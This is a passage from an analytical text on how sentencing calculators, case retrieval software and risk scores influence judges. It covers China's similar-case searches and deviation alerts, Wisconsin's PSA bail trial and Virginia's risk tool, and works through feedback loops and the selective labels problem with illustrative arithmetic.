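Judges' sentences eventually become data for the tools that may have influenced them. Each year the Commission adds the latest fiscal year to JSIN's data and drops the oldest. When it adds fiscal year 2026, almost every sentence in the data will date from after JSIN's launch. JSIN's effect on its own data may still be small. Nobody knows how many of the judges had looked at JSIN or changed their minds because of it.

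A modest fault in a sentencing tool can have a much larger effect if the tool is updated with sentences it has influenced. Suppose judges would give 10 months on average for an offence without a tool. The tool leaves out lenient sentences, so its figure is always 2 months above the true average, and in the first year it shows 12. Judges move halfway from their own view to the tool's figure and give 11 months. If the tool uses only the latest year's sentences, it next shows 13, and judges give 11.5, halfway between 10 and 13. The year after that, the average is 11.75, and it keeps rising towards 12. If the tool had kept its original data, the average would have stayed at 11.

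The long-run average depends on the judges' own average (m), the amount by which the tool overstates the true average (b), and the weight of advice (w):

long-run average = m + b × w / (1 − w)

The table applies this to the same offence, with m = 10 and b = 2.

| Weight of advice | Average sentence if the data never change | Long-run average if the data are updated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.6 months | 10.9 months |
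| 0.5 | 11 months | 12 months |
| 0.8 | 11.6 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 12 months | No limit |

Feedback has little effect when judges give the tool little weight, but at a weight of 0.8 it raises the average sentence from 11.6 months to 18. A five-year pool like JSIN's would slow the rise but not change the final average. The formula also assumes that judges keep their own view of what the offence deserves. New judges who learned the normal sentence from the tool would have no separate view to limit the rise.

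The same process can make a tool look more accurate than it is. If a judge is inclined to give 20 months and a calculator predicts 12, the prediction is wrong by 8 months. If she moves halfway and imposes 16, the recorded error is 4 months. Developers who compare predictions with actual sentences would see smaller errors even though the calculator had not improved.

Training a tool only on sentences passed before it was introduced avoids the problem. The Malaysian system's data, for example, are from 2014 to 2019, before its first use in court. But if the developers never update the data, the recommendations will reflect the attitudes of those years even if judges' views change. It would be better for judges to record the sentence they favour before they see the estimate, and for developers to update the tool with those sentences.

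### Damages in civil cases

Estimates of compensation have the same faults. In March 2020 the French government authorised DataJust, a justice ministry project to extract personal injury awards from appeal decisions of 2017 to 2019 and produce an indicative scale for judges, victims and insurers. The ministry abandoned it in early 2022. The data would have had serious gaps, because many injury claims settle before a court decides them and the parties appeal only some judgments. Awards on appeal may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary claim is worth. A published scale could also influence settlements, since an insurer that knows the average award has little reason to offer more. If the victim accepts that offer, the court gives no judgment, so even an unusually severe injury might never enter the data.

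## Comparable cases chosen by software

Case retrieval software gives a judge a list of past judgments instead of an average. The list's influence depends on which judgments rank highest and what happens to a judge who disagrees with them. China offers the most evidence on both points. Its courts require judges to search for similar cases, and some use software that warns a judge's superiors when a draft judgment departs from earlier ones.

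### How software ranks cases

The simplest systems compare the wording of the text that a judge enters with that of every stored judgment. A widely used method called BM25 adds to a judgment's score for each word the two texts share. Repeated words add somewhat more, and a correction for length stops long judgments from winning just because they contain more words. Rare words also count for more. In a common version of the method, a word's weight is roughly:

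weight = ln(judgments in the collection / judgments that contain the word)

In a collection of 55,000 judgments, a word that appears in half of them has a weight of ln(2), or 0.7. A word that appears in only 55 has a weight of ln(1,000), or 6.9, so it counts about ten times as much.

Giving rare words more weight is a good way to find documents on the same topic, but rare words are not always legally important. If a robber stole a violin at knifepoint, the search may rank other violin thefts highly. The knife matters far more to the sentence, but "knife" has a low weight because it appears in many robbery judgments.

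Newer systems use a trained model that gives "knife" and "blade" similar numbers, so they can find relevant judgments even when the wording differs. Others extract facts, such as the amount stolen, and compare those. A system can also combine methods, using a quick search to find a few dozen candidates and a slower one to rank them. It may then filter the results by court or date before showing the judge the top few.

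Whatever the method, the designers have to decide what makes two cases alike. Suppose a system compares Harris's case with two old ones on five facts.

| Fact | Harris | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Cocaine | Cocaine | Cocaine |
| Quantity | 2 g | 2 g | 2 g |
| Age | 22 | 23 | 41 |
| Record | Minor theft | Minor theft | None |
| Found in a prison | No | Yes | No |
| **Sentence** | **?** | **4 months** | **Fine** |

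If each match earns one point and 23 counts as a match for 22, case A scores 4 and case B scores 3. If the designers give three points for a match on the last fact, because English law treats possession in prison as more serious, case A still scores 4 but case B scores 5. The weight determines whether the judge first sees a prison sentence or a fine. Choosing the weight is a legal judgment about which facts matter, but the judge sees only the resulting order of cases.

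China Justice Observer (2020), a website about Chinese law, quotes the Supreme People's Court's definition of similar cases as those that resemble each other in their facts, issues and application of law. The definition doesn't specify how much each element should count, so it doesn't settle which cases are similar.

Judges who choose comparisons by hand can also choose badly. Overcoming Bias' *Flexible Legal Similarity* describes two experiments in which students, some of them law students, read about a discrimination case and an earlier case cited as precedent. They were more likely to find the earlier case comparable if its outcome supported their own policy views. Software that ignores outcomes avoids this bias, but every judge who uses it then relies on its designers' idea of similarity.

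### Lenient and harsh lists

A judge who reads the top six search results rarely knows what the next 24 would have shown. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters. The researchers, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recruited 94 people who were studying, or about to study, criminal law at master's level or above, 82 of whom had passed China's national judicial examination.

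Each participant sentenced the offenders in four real cases, one each of injury, robbery, rape and murder. The researchers told participants which crime each offender had committed and gave them the relevant law, so they only had to choose the sentence. For each case, the researchers took 30 judgments that a BM25 search had picked from more than 55,000 and divided them by severity of sentence into ten lenient, ten middling and ten harsh.

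Participants saw six of the 30 judgments. A lenient list contained three lenient and three middling ones, a balanced list contained two of each kind, and a harsh list contained three middling and three harsh ones. The researchers randomly chose which list each person saw for each case. They excluded five people who finished in less than half an hour; the average time was about 75 minutes. The table shows the other 89 participants' average sentences in months.

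| Crime | Actual sentence | Lenient list | Balanced list | Harsh list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 7 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 42 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 39 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 156 | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

Compared with balanced lists, harsh lists increased the average sentence for three of the four crimes, by 34 percent for robbery, 14 percent for rape and 20 percent for murder. All three differences were statistically significant. The strongest result was for robbery, where sentences were nearly 17 months longer with harsh lists than with lenient ones, and the median doubled from 24 to 48 months.

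Lenient lists had no significant effect. With them, the average sentence was 4.2 months shorter for robbery, 3.5 months shorter for rape, and slightly longer for murder. People may resist lenient examples more than harsh ones, but groups of about 30 people are too small to establish this, and for rape the lenient list lowered sentences by nearly as much as the harsh list raised them.

One of the murder figures also looks wrong. The paper gives a p-value of 0.20 for the comparison of lenient and balanced lists, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance one time in five if the lists had no effect. But the gap was only 1.5 months, and the murder sentences varied so much that the p-value should be far higher.

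The injury case did not fit the pattern. No difference between its groups was significant, and the group that saw the balanced list had the lowest average. Ten participants chose supervision or detention, the lightest penalties available. Of these, six had seen the harsh list, four the balanced list, and none the lenient list.

In interviews, all ten said the retrieved cases had influenced them. Some thought that similar offenders on the list had received light penalties, so this one should too. Others thought that the offenders on the list had done something much worse and still received less than a year, so this one should get less than that. A judge who reads the cases can contrast their facts with those of her own case, which she can't do if she sees only an average.

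It was reasonable for the participants to give the lists some weight, because six past judgments are evidence of what courts usually do. But all three lists came from the same 30 judgments, so the differences between them contained no information about the offender. If a ranking formula rather than a researcher had chosen the lists, the extra year for robbery would be an unwarranted disparity.

Wang and colleagues accept that most law students lack practical experience and training in sentencing. The participants also did not have to consider local policy or how their sentences fitted with others from the same court. The experiment shows that the choice of cases matters, but because every participant saw a list, it cannot show whether people who see retrieved cases sentence more consistently than people who see none.

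There is some evidence that past cases also influence real judges. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2024) gave Chinese judges a task that resembled their normal work and found that precedent appeared to have a significant influence on their decisions. The judges typically opened earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but they rarely mentioned precedent in their reasons. In earlier surveys, most Chinese judges had said that precedent played at most a marginal role, and the rules forbid them to cite a past decision as the basis for a judgment. A judge's written reasons are therefore poor evidence of how a list of cases affected the decision.

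### Why China's courts require a search

Chinese judges long needed their superiors' approval before giving judgment. The Supreme People's Court abolished the requirement in reforms between 2014 and 2017, because it let people who had not heard a case interfere in it. According to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, the court then worried that unsupervised judges would apply different standards, as had already happened in some courts that dropped the requirement early. It hoped comparing cases with similar ones could replace approval by superiors.

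Local courts had the same concern. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes a report in which the high court of Jiangxi province said that inconsistent rulings were endangering its credibility. Chinese courts also have a history of corruption scandals and of changing their decisions when litigants protest or threaten to. A judge who can point to ten similar judgments has a better answer to an angry litigant or a local official than one who can cite only her own discretion.

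Courts also cite their workload as a reason to use the software. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day, with help from a system based on language models. With that many cases, searching by hand would be slow, but so would reading the judgments the software finds. Reading six judgments per case, at ten minutes each, would take a judge three hours a day.

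The Supreme People's Court published its main opinions on similar-case searches in June 2020. China Justice Observer's *When Should Chinese Judges Retrieve Similar Cases?* (2020) lists four situations in which a judge must search:

- The judges hearing the case disagree about the law and plan to refer it to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee, the court's highest decision-making body.
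- No clear or settled rule applies.
- The court's president or a division head asks for a search.
- A search is necessary for some other reason.

The opinions did not require a search in every case, because judges would not have had time. But Xu (2025) argues in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system* that the flexible last category and the broad scope of supervision quickly made searches an integral part of judges' work.

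The opinions also rank cases by authority. Judges look first for Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects and edits. It had published only 229 of them by May 2024. Judges then look at that court's other cases, then at those of the provincial high court, and finally at those of their own court and any other courts above it. Except for Guiding Cases, judgments from the last three years have priority. A judge must follow a Guiding Case that matches on the facts and the law, but may choose whether to use other cases. She can stop searching once she finds a similar case at one level, so she may find a loosely similar judgment from the Supreme People's Court and never reach an almost identical one from her own court.

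In November 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued measures that widened the range of cases requiring a search. According to China Justice Observer, the system's main purposes are to make the application of law more uniform and to supervise judges.

The Supreme People's Court later limited the software's role in its 2022 opinions on AI in the courts, *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*. They prohibit AI from replacing the judge, however advanced it becomes. Its results are for reference only, and users may decline its help. But the same opinions call for software that sends judges similar cases and software that warns of judgments that deviate from the norm. Judges may therefore have to answer for departing from the similar cases, even if they are free to ignore them.

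In February 2024, China's Supreme People's Court opened a database of selected cases to help judges avoid conflicting rulings, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Launches Database to Help Judges Make More Uniform Decisions* (2024). *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (Wininger, 2024) translates some of its rules. Courts must search the database when they hear a case and refer to similar cases in it when they decide. They may borrow the reasoning of a similar case but may not use the case as the basis of the judgment. The court system considers their use of the database when it evaluates the quality of their work.

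Finder, in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, interprets the duty more narrowly, as one step in a similar-case search when a judge is required to do one. The database had 4,338 edited cases in late 2024, but several experienced judges told her that it had too few in any one area of law to compare. One added that the descriptions left out too many facts. These omissions weaken the main advantage of a list of cases over an average, because a judge who reads an edited case may not find the detail that distinguishes it from her own.

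The official position has not changed since. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### Alerts to a judge's superiors

The Diplomat described early deviation alerts in 2019. If a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases, the software warned the judge's superiors, who could then start a review. Courts used it mainly to check criminal sentences.

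Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes more recent systems, drawing on fieldwork and documents. Some also propose corrections to the draft, and judges must justify a departure to the court's leadership before proceeding. Often the court's own administrators, not the law, define which cases are similar. One provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to "algorithm-watching-person".

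Suppose a court sets its software to send an alert when a sentence differs by more than 30 percent from the average in similar cases, and that average is 10 months. Sentences from 7 to 13 months trigger no alert. A judge who thinks 5 months is right can write a justification for her superiors and wait for their answer, or she can impose 7 and move on to the next case. She may impose 7 even if she is certain that the software selected the wrong cases for comparison.

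An alert can change a judge's sentence without changing her mind. The Tsinghua experiment measured a different influence. Its participants had no superiors to satisfy, so the lists must have changed what they thought the right sentence was. If a judge writes down her own view before she sees the list, her thinking may stay independent, but she will still have to explain her decision afterwards.

A court could use its own records to distinguish the two effects. If judges are avoiding alerts, their sentences should cluster just inside the limits, at 7 and 13 months, with few just outside them. If the lists have changed judges' minds, sentences should move towards 10 months without clustering at either limit. For a stronger test, the court could switch off the alerts in a random half of cases while still showing every judge the list. Any difference between the two halves would be due to the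 alerts.

In 2019, judges who used these systems told The Diplomat that the suggested cases were not similar enough to be of much use, and that experienced judges didn't need them. There is evidence, though, that judges are under pressure to follow earlier decisions. Papagianneas explains that court leaders must supervise cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same or a higher court. In Jiangxi, software flags these cases to a leader, who must choose a response. The leader can probably review the file, ask the judges to reconsider or refer the case to a committee. A lower court's ranking also suffers when a higher court reverses its decisions.

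The platform also limits the leaders, because it records whatever they do. Under the old system, a superior could give instructions orally and leave no trace. A recorded alert may leave a judge with more independence than private pressure from a superior would. But the alert also applies to routine cases that no superior would have taken an interest in.

It is less clear how judges have responded. Papagianneas relied on official reports and does not claim to know how the platforms have changed judges' behaviour. The Jiangxi report admitted that some local courts were not using the platform diligently.

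### Shanghai's 206 system

Prosecutors also use case retrieval. Shanghai's "206" system covers criminal proceedings from pretrial detention to sentencing. According to Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, it uses more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him, to recommend similar cases and predict a sentence.

Using data from Shanghai's prosecution service, Wu and Lin report that cases handled with the system took 23 percent less time. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6 percent of those recommended without it. Wu and Lin present both results as signs of genuine improvement and say the system appears to make sentencing more consistent.

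The difference in acceptance rates could have arisen even if the system had no effect. Suppose judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 percent in complicated ones, whether or not the prosecutor used the software. If 86 percent of the AI-supported recommendations are in simple cases, judges will accept (0.86 × 80) + (0.14 × 50) = 75.8 percent of them. If only 52 percent of the other recommendations are in simple cases, judges will accept (0.52 × 80) + (0.48 × 50) = 65.6 percent. These invented proportions reproduce both reported rates. Simple cases also take less time, so the different mix of cases could account for some or all of the 23 percent difference in time.

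Even if the software did raise the acceptance rate, the sentences might be no better. Chinese law already encourages judges to accept the prosecution's recommendation. Lin and Li, in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, point out that since 2018 courts have been expected, as a general rule, to adopt it when a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment. According to Wu and Lin, these "plea leniency" cases make up 87 percent of criminal cases. A judge may also have seen a prediction from the same system, in which case her agreement with the prosecutor is not independent.

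In plea leniency cases, the prediction can influence the result before a judge is involved. Prosecutors may show the defendant the system's figure during negotiations. In Wu and Lin's example, the prosecutor tells the defendant that he probably faces three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. If he accepts, the prosecutor recommends three years, and the court will generally adopt that. The judgment can then become training data, where the three-year sentence looks like a judge's choice.

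Whether three years is a good offer depends on how the defendants in the data pleaded. If most of them pleaded guilty, the range of three to five years already includes the discounts they received for doing so. A defendant whose offence is at the mild end of that range might get three years for a guilty plea even without the offer. He is unlikely to find this out, because defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it.

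Wu and Lin also found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who see the recommendation first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts call for a different sentence. Prosecutors can also blame the software or its developer for a mistake. In *Access to technology, access to justice*, Wu and Lin (2025) argue that carefully designed procedures can reduce these risks. They propose, for example, that judges form an initial opinion before they consult the AI.

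### Evidence from published judgments

In 2022, Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court said AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' workload by more than a third.

That role is hard to see in the judgments. Xu examined 10,105 judgments that mentioned guiding cases or similar-case searches, most of them from 2019 to 2021. He grouped related judgments and found 2,883 cases or series of cases that involved similar-case searches. In 85 percent of these, one of the parties raised the subject and the court gave no visible response. Judges who did mention a search almost never identified the cases they found. They usually put their analysis in a part of the file that even the parties cannot see.

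The searches may still have had an effect, since, as one court pointed out, judges may search for similar cases without mentioning them in the judgment. In *Detecting the influence of the Chinese guiding cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues argue that citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and look instead for wording that judges reused from Guiding Cases. Xu notes that such research has found that judges rely on Guiding Cases without citing them many times more often than they cite them.

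Xu found signs of institutional pressure. Some appeal courts sent cases back for a new trial because the first court had not searched for similar cases. One judge wrote that a decision of the court directly above his had a weak, latent binding force on him. Yet no appeal court in the sample explicitly overturned a decision for failing to follow a Guiding Case, the kind with the highest status. Judges seem to face more risk for skipping the search than for disagreeing with its results.

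Some judges also used the searches to establish facts, a use that the rules do not mention. One looked up past cases to find the usual daily compensation for the loss of use of a lorry, and explained that this saved the parties money. Another learned about a married couple's finances from two judgments about a different debt. Courts also look up how often a consumer has sued before, to decide whether she is really a consumer or makes a living from such claims. In these cases the software supplies evidence, and a party who doesn't know about the search cannot correct a mistake in that evidence.

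Testing whether searches make sentences more consistent would require comparing sentences in similar cases before and after the duty to search began in 2020, but other changes make that difficult. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Peng studied every judgment for intentional injury from one Chinese court between 2012 and 2017, a period in which courts began to publish their judgments in large numbers. Sentences became more consistent and less severe after publication began. The duty to search did not yet exist, so a later rise in consistency might continue the same trend. The change in plea procedure in 2018 could also have made sentences more alike, because prosecutors began to recommend sentences in most cases.

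The public data have also become less complete. Xu reports that the national database of judgments may have held up to 70 percent of decisions in some years or regions, but from about 2021 the share fell below 10 percent in some areas of law. If courts publish ordinary judgments more readily than unusual ones, the published sentences will look more consistent even if sentencing has not changed.

Even with complete records, a court would need a measure of similarity that does not come from the software. Suppose the software matches Harris with the man who had cocaine in prison, and the judge gives Harris the same four months. The court has treated like cases alike by the software's measure, but a lawyer who read both files would say that the offences differed in seriousness.

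## Risk scores and what judges do with them

Later events can show that a risk score was wrong, so researchers can test whether scores make judges' decisions more accurate as well as more consistent. They have measured the effects of risk scores better than those of any other kind of estimate, and one team ran a randomised trial in a working court.

### The Wisconsin trial

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the checklist on which Harris scored 4 out of 6 for risk of missing court. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make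 better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

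Judges agreed with the PSA 75.5 percent of the time when they saw it and almost 70 percent of the time when they didn't, so the higher rate alone doesn't show heavy reliance. The reliance level counts only cases where the judge and the tool initially disagree. Without the PSA, they disagreed in 30.1 percent of cases, and showing it to judges raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If the PSA never pushed a judge away from its recommendation, the reliance level was therefore about 5.6 / 30.1, or 19 percent, with a margin of error from about 6 to 32 percent.

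The PSA's true influence may have been somewhat larger, because the same judge decided cases with and without it. Anything the judge learned from the scores could have carried over to the cases without them.

The researchers had to count two kinds of error to find out whether the decisions improved. A judge can demand bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or give a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The researchers can observe only the second kind, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

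The total number of needless bail orders is unknown, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the judge gives 750 signature bonds in each. Without the PSA, 150 of the 750 people released on these bonds commit a new crime and 600 do not. With the PSA, 140 commit a new crime and 610 do not. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 10 more of these people got a signature bond with the PSA, then 10 fewer had to post bail needlessly. The PSA would have prevented 20 errors, 10 of each kind.

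In the real data, the PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The researchers describe these interim results as an illustration of their method, so the full trial could still produce different results.

Judges would probably not have made better decisions by following the PSA more often. It recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA would have substantially increased needless bail, without clearly identifying more of the people who went on to miss court or offend.

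Which system is better also depends on how one weighs the errors. For new violent crime, the judge's unaided decisions were better if a needless bail order is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to demand bail from someone who then commits a violent crime. The comparison is inconclusive for anyone who considers the second error more than about three times as bad as the first. A less severe county policy might also have produced better advice from the same scores.

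*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect. But it found some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. If that pattern is real, the same advice affected judges differently depending on the defendant's sex, which the PSA does not use as a factor.

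### Virginia's tick box

Virginia used a risk score to decide which convicted offenders could safely avoid jail or prison. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994, and it aimed to free up prison beds by diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders to other punishments. From July 2002, courts throughout the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison.

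The judge received a worksheet with the guideline range on its cover. If the score was under a cutoff, the probation officer or prosecutor ticked the box "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" below the range. The alternative was usually probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who faced prison. The judge could ignore the tick, and the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* now expressly requires the judicial officer to make the decision.

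*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but that the tool brought no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration. The 2019 version, which gives a longer account of the evidence, first compares people just below the cutoff with people just above it, who should be nearly identical except for the tick. Those with a tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

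The second test compares sentences before and after July 2002, using offenders the tool did not cover to adjust for other changes. The average sentence for nonviolent offenders did not change overall, but it fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The state had intended a ticked box only to make sentences more lenient, but judges seem to have treated an unticked box as a reason to be harsher.

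A separate tool for sex offences also had an effect that its designers did not intend. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet after the tool's introduction, sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism, because they could cite it if the offender committed another crime. This explanation, which several judges had suggested to them, is plausible but unproven. If it is right, some judges used the score to defend sentences they already preferred.

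### Why judges overrode the tool

Judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, and age was one of the main reasons. Being under 30 added 13 points to the risk score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. Judges often see youth as a reason for leniency. Among people with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give an alternative punishment to those under 23.

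A judge who rejects a risk tool's advice about a 20-year-old may fully accept that he is likely to reoffend but think his youth makes him less to blame. An override is therefore poor evidence that a judge distrusts the forecast. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

Stevenson and Doleac report in their 2023 appendix that Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence before the same judge. Judges may have known relevant facts that are missing from the data, but the gap is a warning sign of selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice more readily for some groups than others.

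The tool did not detectably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state, because judges had already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before its introduction. But among the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cutoff, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to higher risk scores and partly to judges giving white defendants with high scores more leniency.

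A racial gap can also widen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in mostly white counties follow advice to release people, while judges in mostly Black counties ignore it. More white defendants in the state will then go free. Earlier research on pretrial tools found that racial disparities grew after courts adopted the tools, largely because some regions used them more than others.

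Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the lawyers had already agreed on. The risk score was available during those negotiations, so some apparent overrides by judges were really bargains between lawyers.

The tick's effect at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Judges may have decided that the tool was not useful, or stopped noticing a box they saw every day.

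### Did following the tool reduce reoffending?

Another study of Virginia seems to reach a much more favourable conclusion. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports Yi-Jen Ho's analysis of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and theft convictions. The tool's recommendations increased low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for theft. Jail terms were almost a month shorter on average for people with such a recommendation.

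Ho's figures concern people whom the tool rated as low risk, so they are compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change. Suppose courts jail 40 of 50 low-risk offenders and 40 of 50 others. After adopting a tool, they jail 37 of the low-risk group and 43 of the others. Fewer low-risk offenders go to jail, but the total is still 80.

Ho also found that judges declined to follow lenient advice more often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6 percent less likely than similar white defendants to get an alternative punishment, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in how often low-risk offenders got an alternative, but they had risk scores for only about 9,400 people from the tool's first two years. Ho's much larger sample could detect a smaller difference.

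Ho's claim that following the tool reduces reoffending is harder to accept. It is based on cases in which the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration. When the judge agreed, about 14 percent of offenders committed another crime, compared with 25.7 percent when the judge chose incarceration instead.

Judges choose when to override the tool, however, and they may do so for the people most likely to reoffend. Suppose some offenders with a tick have a 10 percent chance of reoffending and others have a 30 percent chance, whether or not they are jailed. If 80 percent of the people judges divert are in the safer group, the reoffending rate among those diverted will be (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 30) = 14 percent. If only 21.5 percent of the people judges jail are in the safer group, the rate among those jailed will be (0.215 × 10) + (0.785 × 30) = 25.7 percent. These proportions are invented, but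 they produce both of Ho's figures even though following the tool has no benefit and the judges are good at spotting risks it missed.

Incarceration might also make people more likely to reoffend, as Ho's interpretation requires. The comparison at the cutoff tests this more fairly, because the two groups are separated by the tick rather than by the judge's view of the person. Stevenson and Doleac found that people just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. Part of the reason is that people in prison have fewer opportunities to commit crimes, but the difference was still 6 points after seven years.

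The size of this effect is doubtful. An 8-point fall in new charges is surprisingly large for a 6-point rise in incarceration, even allowing for longer sentences. A similar analysis of new convictions found no significant effect. Still, the result is in the opposite direction from Ho's claim. Neither study gives good grounds for telling judges that following the tool will reduce crime.

### Which overrides help

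If some judges override a tool wisely and others badly, average results will hide the difference. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang looked for such differences among 62 bail judges who received cases at random, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review.

For a rough version of the comparison, suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, some of them against the tool's advice, and 12 fail to return. If the tool had chosen which 80 to release, perhaps 16 would have failed to return. In that case, the judge's overrides improved on the tool at the same release rate. The 16 is an estimate because the tool would have released some people this judge detained, but the behaviour of similar people released by other judges provides the missing information.

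Some judges did better than the tool and others did worse. To find out why, the researchers added facts from the case files, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. These facts helped a model predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the worse ones. The better judges were much less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases involved aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to detain people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or offend.

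The better judges apparently used relevant facts that the tool lacked, while the others reacted to details that only looked relevant. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers 62 judges. The difference also means that advising all judges to override the tool less often, or more often, would improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'.

### Do judges use algorithms too little?

The main evidence that judges should rely more on algorithms comes from Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 bail study. Their model outperformed judges in simulations, but to measure its performance, they had to address the selective labels problem. If the model would release someone a judge detained, nobody knows whether that person would have returned to court.

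Differences between judges partly solve this problem. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants at random, and one releases 90 of 100 while the other releases 80. The researchers can use the model to pick out the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treat them as detained. They know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If 12 of the model's group fail and 16 of the strict judge's group do, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how they would have behaved.

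Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report simulated reductions of up to 24.7 percent in crime or up to 41.9 percent in detention. Crime in this study mostly meant missed court dates. The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. Stricter judges detained additional people from all levels of risk, rather than just the next riskiest.

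These gains are calculated as if the model made the decisions, whereas courts normally use a score as advice. The calculation also assumes that the judges were trying to do what the model does. The law in that setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so the assumption is more reasonable there than it would be in sentencing. But Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to detain young people, and a simulation would count some of that leniency as bad prediction.

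Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims, and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether replacing every decision would also improve them depended on the weight given to each type of error.

Judges' attitudes offer some support for the idea that they use algorithms too little. In *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*, Fine, Le and Miller (2023) analysed 381 judges' answers to a question about whether AI could remove bias from bail and sentencing. They found considerable aversion to algorithms and worries that AI would worsen bias. In a Virginia survey, only half of judges always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk score, and one judge compared using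 it to visiting a psychic.

Judges who distrust an algorithm are making a mistake only if it deserves more weight than they give it. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's tool had an area under the curve of only 0.579, where 0.5 is chance. A more elaborate model that used many more facts scored 0.591, so the main problem was that low-level offenders' future crimes are hard to predict. A judge who gave the Virginia score little weight probably acted sensibly, though Kleinberg and colleagues' model would have deserved more weight.

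### Pooled studies and experiments

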